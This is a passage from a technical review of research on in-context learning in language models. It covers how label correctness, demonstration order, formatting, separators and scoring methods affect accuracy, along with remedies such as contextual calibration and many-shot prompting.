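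Min and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly acquired the link between inputs and labels during training. They wrote that their results suggest models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up that link. Models do learn from the prompt in a broader sense that includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format.

However, a small loss from random labels doesn't prove that a model ignores the pairing, because a model with a strong prior against flipped labels can take full account of the pairing and still lose little. In the earlier flipped-label calculation, each demonstration multiplied or divided the odds of flipped labels by nine. With 16 random labels and a 10 per cent prior for flipped labels, the ideal predictor would switch to flipped answers in 40 per cent of prompts. With a prior of one in a million, it would switch in only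 4 per cent, because at least 12 of the 16 labels would have to be wrong. Flipping all 16 labels is a better test, since the ideal predictor would then switch under either prior.

### When correct labels matter

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) objected that averages over many datasets hide large effects. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Min and colleagues had also noted exceptions. In the largest, random labels caused a loss of nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

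To measure the effect, Yoo and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy $y$ as the percentage of correct labels $s$ varied:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the sensitivity to labels. Across 17 classification datasets it averaged about 0.3, so making half the labels wrong would cost about 15 points. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. They also calculated how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

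$$\frac{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{none}}}$$

If accuracy is 80 per cent with correct labels, 74 with random labels and 60 with no demonstrations, the ratio is 6/20, or 0.3.

Sensitivity was low on tasks the model could barely do even with correct labels. This matters for the earlier result because a model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose, so including such tasks in an average makes labels look unimportant. Channel scoring and more detailed task descriptions also lowered sensitivity, and adding demonstrations raised it.

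Label imbalance may explain part of the effect on the hate-speech data. Most of its texts are not hateful, so flipping the labels marks most examples in the prompt as hateful, and a model could start to overuse that label without learning any rule. When Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label on the unbalanced datasets, sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for the larger GPT-NeoX. Labels also mattered in later experiments. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping them usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse on tasks they could otherwise do.

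### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether demonstrations could override what a model had learned in training. They used five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. The seven tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and deciding whether one text follows from another. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label.

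In the first experiment, the researchers flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true ones. On six tasks with two labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, the most advanced InstructGPT model they tested, fell from 90.3 per cent with no labels flipped to 22.5 per cent with all of them flipped, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5 per cent of the time. Small models' answers changed little. GPT-3 was in between. Its accuracy fell to about chance but no lower, which means that the flipped labels affected its answers but it did not learn the flipped rule.

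Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge appears with scale. PaLM gives the cleanest evidence, because its three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, were trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent when all labels were flipped. The comparison among OpenAI's models is weaker, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, which also differed from GPT-3 in their training. Wei and colleagues counted GPT-3 with 175 billion weights as a "small" model because it behaved like the smaller ones.

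In the second experiment, "foo" and "bar" replaced the normal labels, so the labels gave no clue to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. With eight demonstrations per label, the two smaller versions of PaLM stayed near chance at deciding whether one text followed from another, and only the largest did clearly better. On the same task, the largest Codex model exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

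Accuracy, measured by how often answers followed the demonstrations, was almost always higher with meaningless labels than with flipped ones. This makes sense because a label like "foo" has no established meaning for the demonstrations to override. Someone who needs an unusual classification rule may therefore get better results by inventing label names than by giving familiar words new meanings.

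Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, learned meaningless labels better than PaLM did. The 8-billion-weight version beat its base model by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-weight base model. But no Flan-PaLM model followed flipped labels often enough for its accuracy to fall below chance. Instruction tuning had used labels with their normal meanings, so it may have strengthened the model's reliance on those meanings as well as its ability to learn new ones.

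### How recognition and learning change with size

Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. For recognition, they kept the natural wording of the prompt and chose the labels at random. For learning, they removed the wording that described the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these replacements for each prompt, because a model can associate even "0" with "negative".

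Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. With only eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model already scored about 10 points above chance, and the smallest OPT model about 5. Accuracy with arbitrary codes rose steeply with model size and prompt length. Small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 to match their accuracy with normal prompts and correct labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but stayed below its accuracy with normal prompts and correct labels. Accuracy with arbitrary codes rose more steeply for sentiment than for deciding whether one text follows from another.

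The flat result for random labels may understate how much task recognition improves with model size. A larger model could be better at recognising the task but also more easily misled by wrong input-label pairs, and the two effects could cancel out.

GPT-3's results with arbitrary labels are compatible with its results with flipped labels, although it seems to behave differently in the two cases. A model can learn from the prompt that an arbitrary code such as "7" means a bad review and still be unable to learn that "positive" does, because only the flipped label contradicts what it learned in training.

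Recognition and learning may also compete while a model trains. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that more competition correlated strongly with worse in-context learning performance. This correlation doesn't show that competition causes the worse performance. However, when they combined two small models adaptively, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

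### Formal tasks and a formal definition of learning

The tasks so far used ordinary sentences, and a model may know a lot about sentiment even when the labels are new. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tried to keep such knowledge from helping by using nine tasks built from artificial symbols. In one, the model had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros, as 1001 does. In others, it had to work out whether one string is the reverse of another, whether a series of moves leads out of a maze, or how much money is left after purchases from a vending machine.

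His definition of learning comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when a procedure has learned a task. After receiving examples from a distribution $P$, a learner $f$ should make few errors on a test set $E$ from another distribution $Q$:

$$\Pr\left[\text{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon\right]\ge1-\delta$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, for example, the learner must have an error rate of no more than 10 per cent on at least 95 per cent of test sets. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner works, so a model with fixed weights and a prompt full of examples qualifies. In this sense, de Wynter calls in-context learning a form of learning. Experiments must then measure how well a model learns a particular task. His standard is more demanding than the usual PAC guarantee, which covers only test inputs from the same distribution as the examples.

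Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, had already applied PAC theory to models whose training text is a mixture of tasks. They proved that such a model can learn these tasks efficiently from a prompt, but mainly by identifying which task the prompt shows. The artificial symbols were meant to make this identification harder.

de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and Phi-3.5 MoE Instruct with up to 100 demonstrations, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations under every style of prompt, and the average peaked at 50 to 100. The differences between models narrowed. With many demonstrations, even prompts whose instructions consisted of random words did nearly as well as normal ones.

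Bayes' rule gives a reason an instruction's wording matters less in prompts with many demonstrations. If an instruction favours the correct rule by 30 to 1 and each independent demonstration favours it by 2 to 1, five demonstrations together favour it by 32 to 1 and outweigh the instruction.

The models did worse when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the demonstrations, and their performance fell further as the difference grew. The effect was strongest for automatically optimised instructions and for chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps. Average accuracy also differed by up to 31 points between closely related tasks. On about half the tasks, simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average.

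de Wynter concludes that the models rely on statistical patterns in the prompt instead of the relations that define the task. Suppose that most valid maze paths in the demonstrations happen to be short. A model could do well by judging length, but it would fail on long valid paths. This is learning by his definition of the process, but it generalises poorly.

But low accuracy can have another cause. A model that answers in one step may be unable to count zeros, no matter how clear the examples are, just as GPT-3 could not reverse words. The study also excluded reasoning models, and the four models it tested date from 2023 and 2024, so its results may not hold for the models now in use.

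### Memorised text or a general procedure

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models repeat patterns memorised in training or apply a general procedure to whatever is in the prompt. The study used Pythia, a family of open base models with saved copies from many points in training. Four of the six tasks used random tokens, so the exact prompts were unlikely to be in the training text.

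In one task, the model had to predict the next token of a repeated random sequence, as in the earlier "kettle seven moss kettle" example. A harder version inserted different random tokens into each copy. In another task, the demonstrations showed that the answer was always the token at a certain position, such as the second of three. The remaining two tasks drew on knowledge from training. One swapped the capitals of Canada and Germany, gave Canada's new capital as Berlin, and required the model to name Germany's. The answer, Ottawa, did not appear in the prompt.

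Niu and colleagues found that models could follow patterns made of random tokens, which is evidence against pure memorisation. But the models did worse when the tokens were rare or the pattern was harder to detect, whereas a symbolic algorithm, such as "find the earlier copy and repeat what came next", should work equally well for any token. The researchers therefore concluded that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a fully general algorithm. This qualifies the account of induction heads, in which the procedure does not depend on the particular words.

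Poor vectors are one possible explanation for the effect of rare tokens. A network has had little training on these tokens, so a general copying procedure could fail because it cannot match their vectors reliably. The experiment shows that the whole model is not a symbolic algorithm, but part of it could still work like one.

Niu and colleagues also tracked these abilities during training. The gap between common and rare tokens tended to stabilise, while the gap between easy and hard versions of a task usually persisted. Accuracy rose gradually and predictably on complex tasks. It appeared to rise suddenly on simple copying tasks, but the checkpoints may have been too far apart to show a gradual change.

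### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A demonstration can also do harm when its label is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs but kept each answer correct. In sentiment tasks, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say…" and changed the label from positive to negative to match. They added irrelevant numbers to word problems, such as the weight of marbles in a question about how many there were. In logic problems, they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises.

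The experiments used instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The sentiment tests used 32 demonstrations, with between 25 and 100 per cent of them replaced, and averaged results over 100 random selections. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in all the model families, in some cases below its level with no demonstrations. Across the three kinds of task, the harm was greatest for smaller models, harder problems and larger shares of altered demonstrations.

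Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of a demonstration as the error without it minus the error with it. If a model errs on 12 per cent of test questions without a demonstration and 15 per cent with it, the demonstration's usefulness is −3 percentage points. Unlike a demonstration's correctness, its usefulness depends on the other demonstrations and on the test questions.

They suggest that the harm occurs because a model infers more from a prompt than the task, including which features of the input are important. A prompt full of negated praise fits the rule "judge the sentiment", but it also fits "reverse the obvious sentiment". The second rule gives the wrong answer for "I can say this is a beautiful place". A model that adopted it would have learned the wrong rule from the pairs.

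Two controls make it less likely that the models had instead lost track of the task. Every demonstration and query included an explicit instruction to judge sentiment, and in a separate test the researchers replaced demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." They report that these comparisons, together with tests on similarly altered queries, suggest that the evidence in the prompt had shifted, not that the models generally failed to recognise the task or understand the altered sentences.

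### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in model size and the number of demonstrations in the prompt. Min and colleagues did most of their experiments on models with up to 13 billion weights and used 16 demonstrations. Wei and colleagues found the strongest effects in newer or larger models, with 32 demonstrations on two-label tasks. Both groups found that small models mostly kept the usual meanings of the labels. Size explains only part of the disagreement, since Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity to labels stopped rising at about 6 billion weights, although accuracy with correct labels kept improving.

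The effect of post-training varied between models. Random labels lowered MetaICL's score by less than 1 point. When the labels in the demonstrations were flipped, Flan-PaLM mostly kept to the usual labels, but text-davinci-002 used the flipped ones despite its own instruction training. The content of the training data seems to matter more than whether a model had post-training. A model trained mainly on tasks in which "positive" always has its usual meaning gets little training in using it any other way.

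The effect of wrong demonstrations also depends on how closely the task resembles the training text. A model can recognise film reviews and apply familiar labels even when the demonstrations label them wrongly, but to do well on an arbitrary code it has to use the pairings in the demonstrations. Averages over familiar and unfamiliar tasks therefore depend heavily on how many of each the researchers include.

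### What answers alone cannot settle

A model that follows flipped labels may have learned a new rule from the prompt, or it may have recognised reversed labels as a familiar situation and inverted its usual answers. Either way, its answers would be the same. Arbitrary codes leave a similar doubt, as Pan and colleagues conceded, because the model may learn only which code stands for each familiar label. GPT-3's invented word tasks require more than learning a new label, but similar puzzles may have been in its training data.

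Success on an unfamiliar task is also hard to interpret. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (2025) reports that models trained on several tasks tend to apply whichever function from training gives a low error on the examples in the prompt. If a familiar function fits a new task well, a model can appear to have learned the task when it has only selected that function. Testing the model on inputs where the familiar function and the new rule give different answers would show which one it is using.

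A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to extract the information from the prompt. Lepori and colleagues found models whose activations contained a structure from the prompt that their answers did not reflect. Different behaviours can also produce the same average score. A model could reach 75 per cent accuracy by using the right rule in half the prompts and guessing between two labels in the rest, or by applying a partly correct rule in every prompt.

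Interventions inside the model can test some of these possibilities. Todd and colleagues took function vectors from ordinary prompts and used them to restore much of the accuracy lost to shuffled labels. This shows that information about a familiar task can work separately from the pairs in a particular prompt. In a comparable experiment on flipped labels, researchers could look for a component that reverses the model's usual answers, then remove it. If the usual answers returned, that would be evidence that the model was inverting stored knowledge.

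## Experiments that change the order and format of the prompt

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers can also keep the task, the demonstrations and their labels fixed and change only how the prompt presents them. They reorder the demonstrations, change the punctuation or reword the question.

### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four labelled sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. They prompted the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3 per cent, close to chance, to 93.4 per cent.

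They traced much of this variation to three biases. The first is a bias towards answers that are frequent in the prompt. On LAMA, the collection of facts, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the demonstrations, when only a quarter should have. The second is towards recent answers. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, nearly 90 per cent of the model's answers were "negative", although the test reviews were evenly divided. The third is towards words that are common in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

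The first two biases are reasonable in a model of ordinary text, where a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again. In a few-shot prompt they make predictions worse, because the order of the reviews doesn't help predict the next review's label.

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases typically shift the model's answer probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, the model gave so many reviews a probability above 0.5 of being "positive" that it often mislabelled bad ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 would have given an accuracy of 94 per cent, because the model still tended to give good reviews higher probabilities than bad ones.

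### Contextual calibration

Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the bias by replacing the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and leaving the demonstrations in place. An unbiased model should then give each label the same probability. If $C$ is the demonstrations, $x$ the query and $\varnothing$ the empty input, the corrected probability of label $y$ is

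$$q(y)=\frac{p(y\mid C,x)\,/\,p(y\mid C,\varnothing)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid C,x)\,/\,p(y'\mid C,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 on the empty input and 0.6 on a review, and gives "negative" 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing each label's probability on the review by its probability on the empty input gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

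Brown and colleagues had used a similar ratio, but they measured the bias after a bare "Answer:". Contextual calibration measures it with the demonstrations present, so it also corrects for the bias that a particular prompt introduces. The table shows its effect on the accuracy of the largest GPT-3, in per cent:

| Task | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
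| Encyclopedia topics | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| Types of question | 8 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
| Film reviews | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

On news topics, calibration also reduced the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.9 points to 1.3.

With two labels, the formula only moves the cut-off, from 0.5 to 0.7 in the worked example, so the method can't help if the prompt has left the model unable to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Nor can it help if the model is already unbiased, which may be why results on film reviews didn't improve.

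Contextual calibration can do harm if the empty input is not really neutral. In the example, the 0.7 might reflect only how the model treats a missing review, in which case the original answer, "positive", could have been right. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports that, with four demonstrations, contextual calibration raised the average accuracy of BLOOM, an open model, across nine datasets from 71.7 to 75.9 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 72.2 to 70.4. The method also needs the probabilities of the labels, which some commercial services do not provide.

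### The order of the demonstrations

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether some orders of the examples in a prompt work better than others. They took four film reviews, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Some orders gave more than 85 per cent accuracy and others about 50 per cent.

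A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7 per cent with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05 between the 2.7-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3. Adding demonstrations raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation. Larger models varied less on some tasks. The standard deviation across prompts for the largest GPT-3 was 0.6 points on film reviews, but still 7.3 on separating subjective from objective sentences.

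Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Calibration, which targets this kind of error, raised accuracy considerably, but in a test on GPT-2 accuracy still varied widely from one order to another.

Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose an order without extra labelled data. They had the model write new inputs, discarded the labels it gave them, and ran every order on these inputs. One of their scores for an order is the entropy of the predicted labels:

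$$-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the inputs that receive label $v$. An order that produces 90 per cent "positive" scores 0.33, and one that produces an even split scores 0.69, so the second is preferable. For the largest GPT-2, choosing orders in this way raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.8 to 81.8 per cent. The entropy method's average relative gain across 11 tasks was 13 per cent. However, the score relies on the labels being about equally common. If only 5 per cent of the messages a filter receives are spam, the score would favour an order that marks far too many as spam.

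### Spaces, colons and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the formatting. They wrote a grammar of plausible formats, which differ in spacing, separators, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and recorded the spread, which is the best accuracy minus the worst.

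The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. In a task that asked whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent. A model could score as low as 4.3 per cent by nearly always choosing one rare label. Invalid answers cannot explain the score, because Sclar and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the valid labels and counted an answer as correct if the right label had the highest.

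Part of a typical spread may be noise. If formatting did nothing except reshuffle which questions a model got right, the highest and lowest of ten scores of around 50 per cent on 1,000 questions would differ by about five points on average. Noise of that size can't explain the larger spreads, and a fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats, the median spread for GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.2.

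Researchers found that improving a prompt's format in small steps is not a reliable way to reach a good one. They made two small changes to a format in succession and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three formats' scores were in random order.

### How much sensitivity remains

The largest recent effect comes from changing the character between demonstrations. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, such as a line break, a comma or "#". On the exam questions of MMLU, the difference between the best and worst separator was 16 to 29 points for four open models, and 45.6 points for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o scored 33.0 per cent with its worst separator, the question mark, and averaged 69.3 per cent across all 30. The question mark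 alone accounts for more than half of the variance among its 30 scores, and most separators made much less difference.

Newer commercial models seem to cope better with formatting, but less well with damaged text. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, without demonstrations. The table gives the average loss in percentage points from the most harmful change in each group:

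| Model | Typos, split words, extra spaces | Symbols or blanks around the prompt | Added personas or remarks | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These results are worst cases, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 points. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

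Rewording logic questions can affect GPT-5.4's answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of questions, each with a basic version and logically equivalent rewordings. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9 per cent of the basic versions right, but they were consistent across the whole family in only 86.6 and 60.3 per cent of cases, respectively. GPT-5.4-mini handled the passive voice almost perfectly and had most trouble with contrapositives, which turn "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". Contrapositives add a step of reasoning, so they change more than the presentation. Consistency across a family is also a strict measure, because a model that answered each of five rewordings correctly 97 per cent of the time, independently, would get all five right only 86 per cent of the time.

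On factual questions, average accuracy can hide how many individual results change when the wording does. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the short questions of the SimpleQA benchmark lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 38.3 to 37.4 per cent, but the mismatch rate between original and paraphrase was 13.9 per cent. If rewording 1,000 questions makes 70 right answers wrong and 61 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, even though 131 results have changed.

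Paraphrasing the prompt has almost no effect on some tasks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models to choose what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. Across 262 prompts, paraphrasing made no statistically reliable difference to how often they put the living subject first.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models within a family are less sensitive, and that post-trained models are usually less sensitive than their base models. Su and colleagues found little improvement from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B on MMLU, and a wider spread for the larger model on a test of common sense. Romanou and colleagues also argue against relying on scale, but their average loss halved from 11.5 points with the 8B model to 5.7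 with the 70B model. Larger size seems to reduce sensitivity to some changes but not others.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring rather than the model. Exact matching rejects right answers in the wrong format. Comparing the probabilities of the option letters has a similar weakness, because a prompt can lead the model to start its answer with some other word.

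Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared the usual scoring with a judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one. On school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates when it was scored by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, using the judge raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

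The older experiments partly support this argument. Zhao and colleagues recovered high accuracy by moving a cut-off. In the experiments by Sclar and colleagues, the apparent effect of format depended on the scoring rule. Under exact matching, 24 per cent of small format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11 per cent when they ranked the valid labels by probability.

The data from Hua and colleagues also show that individual answers can change with the template even when the average is stable. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this happened for nearly half the questions. Random sampling was not the cause, because the models always chose the most probable token.

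The measured instability depends on how one counts it. The 27 per cent includes every question for which even one of the 12 templates gives a different result. The paper's agreement statistic implies that two randomly chosen templates would disagree on at most 9 per cent of the questions. That is far less than the spread under the usual scoring suggested, but it would matter to someone who needs one particular answer.

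The comparison changes the form of the answer as well as the scoring. A judge reads a full answer, which may include an explanation, and writing an explanation can help a model reach the right option, so this could account for some of the added stability. The 12 templates also didn't include reordered demonstrations or typos. The evidence suggests that rigid scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity, especially on multiple-choice tests, but that a smaller, real effect remains on individual questions.

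### One prompt is one sample

A benchmark score from a single prompt measures a model's ability under one of many reasonable ways to present the task. Across the 30 separators that Su and colleagues tried, GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Averaging over ten randomly chosen separators would reduce the standard error to 2.8 points. Choosing the best of ten would inflate the score, as when researchers use development data to pick the number of demonstrations.

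The format can also change which model scores higher, because it does not affect all models equally. Su and colleagues could put any of the open models they compared in first place on MMLU by choosing the separator. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-70B with LLaMA-2-13B and found that when either model won by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other would win by at least 2 points in another format. In three quarters of these reversals, the differences in both formats were statistically significant, so a significance test on one format does not rule out a reversal in another.

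Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure overstates the effect, since it counts even a swap between two nearly equal models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was about 0.9 when they split words or put spaces around punctuation, but only about 0.65 when they surrounded the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks.

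They also divided the variance in correct answers into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Prompts accounted for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Prompts can account for a large share even when a model is rarely wrong. For example, if a model always gets 90 questions in 100 right and gets each of the other ten right with half of the wordings, its accuracy is 95 per cent, and prompts account for 53 per cent of the variance.

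A model's confidence on one wording of a prompt is weak evidence of reliability. With the biased prompt that Zhao and colleagues examined, the model confidently labeled bad reviews "positive". Confidence does carry some information, since *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's confidence correlated with its stability across prompts. But the direct test is to ask the same question in several ways. Running the same prompt many times measures only the variation from sampling.

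### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is a clearer prompt. When Su and colleagues added a line that named the separator, average accuracy on MMLU rose by about 3 points for two Llama models and by 14 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared minimal prompts with full instructions on three tasks and six models. The full instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation. Adding demonstrations to the minimal prompts removed most of the extra sensitivity. So some sensitivity is a reasonable response to a prompt that does not list the allowed labels.

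Reasoning before answering has mixed results. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency on the logic families from 60.3 to 85.4 per cent, but brought no overall gain for GPT-5.4. Romanou and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from damaged text only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Calibration produced some of the largest gains, of 20 points or more, but these were for GPT-3 on classification tasks where the model strongly favoured some labels. A current model that already scores near the maximum is unlikely to gain as much.

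Another approach is to word the question in several ways and take the model's most common answer. If a model answers a question correctly under 70 per cent of wordings, and its errors are independent, a vote over five wordings is right 84 per cent of the time. If the model is right under only 30 per cent of wordings, the vote is right 16 per cent of the time. Voting makes answers more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on questions that the model usually gets right. Errors across wordings are also unlikely to be fully independent, and using five wordings takes five times as much computation as using one.

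Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared ways of training models to be less sensitive to prompt wording, using four models from two families. On average, 54 per cent of the variation in results on individual examples came from the combination of wording and example. A wording that helped on one question hurt on another, so searching for one good template can't remove this variation.

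Fine-tuning on several paraphrases of each prompt raised average accuracy the most, but didn't reliably make individual answers more stable. Sadrieh suggests that the paraphrases interfere with each other during training. For 57 per cent of the weights, at least two paraphrases pushed the weight in opposite directions. He adapted methods that keep only the changes in the majority direction. If three paraphrases would change a weight by +3, +2 and −1, ordinary training uses the average, 1.33, while these methods drop the −1 and use the average of the other two, 2.5. In models where training could change all the weights, these methods nearly halved the variation on individual examples while reducing accuracy only slightly.

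Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with randomly varied separators, but it remained as sensitive to the choice of separator as before. They suspect this is because their training data contained no few-shot prompts, so the model never had to use a separator to tell one demonstration from the next.

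## Long prompts, long conversations and the model's own output

Current models accept hundreds of pages of text, enough for a whole training set. In a long conversation, the model itself may have written most of the context.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, put more than 2,000 labelled examples in some prompts. The models, most with about 7 billion weights, sorted short texts into 6 to 151 categories, such as "top up failed" for a message to a bank. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by 36.8 points on average. On some datasets, prompting did better than fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

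Much of this gain may come from covering all the categories. If 151 categories are equally common, 10 random examples cover about 10 of them, 100 examples about 73, and 1,000 nearly all. Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, improved at first on the dataset with 151 categories, partly because they gave fewer answers outside the valid categories, but they soon levelled off.

Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether the examples need to influence one another. Accuracy stayed nearly the same when they restricted attention so that each example could draw only on nearby examples, while the query could still draw on all of them. This suggests that the model mainly looks up examples relevant to the query rather than building one rule from the whole set. Some variety among nearby examples seems to matter, because grouping the examples by category in a prompt with 1,169 examples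 lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

Choosing the examples carefully matters less in long prompts. On the bank messages, picking examples similar to the query added 51.5 points when the prompt had one example but only 4.9 when it had 1,500. Shuffling the examples changed fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with 10, so the order effects found in short prompts weaken, at least for classification. The main disadvantage of long prompts is the extra computation, since the model has to attend to all the examples for every query. Bertsch and colleagues note that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 for a user who needs to limit the compute used per answer.

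### Worked solutions and reasoning models

Most evidence on very long few-shot prompts comes from classification tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used up to 128 demonstrations per prompt, each with a written solution. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions about detective stories. They compared general models with reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering.

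General models got steadily better at classification as the number of examples grew, but their results on the reasoning tasks were unstable and often got worse. This happened even with Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved on mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two reasoning models, with the demonstrations in their original order:

| Model and task | 16 solutions | 32 | 64 | 128 |
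|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
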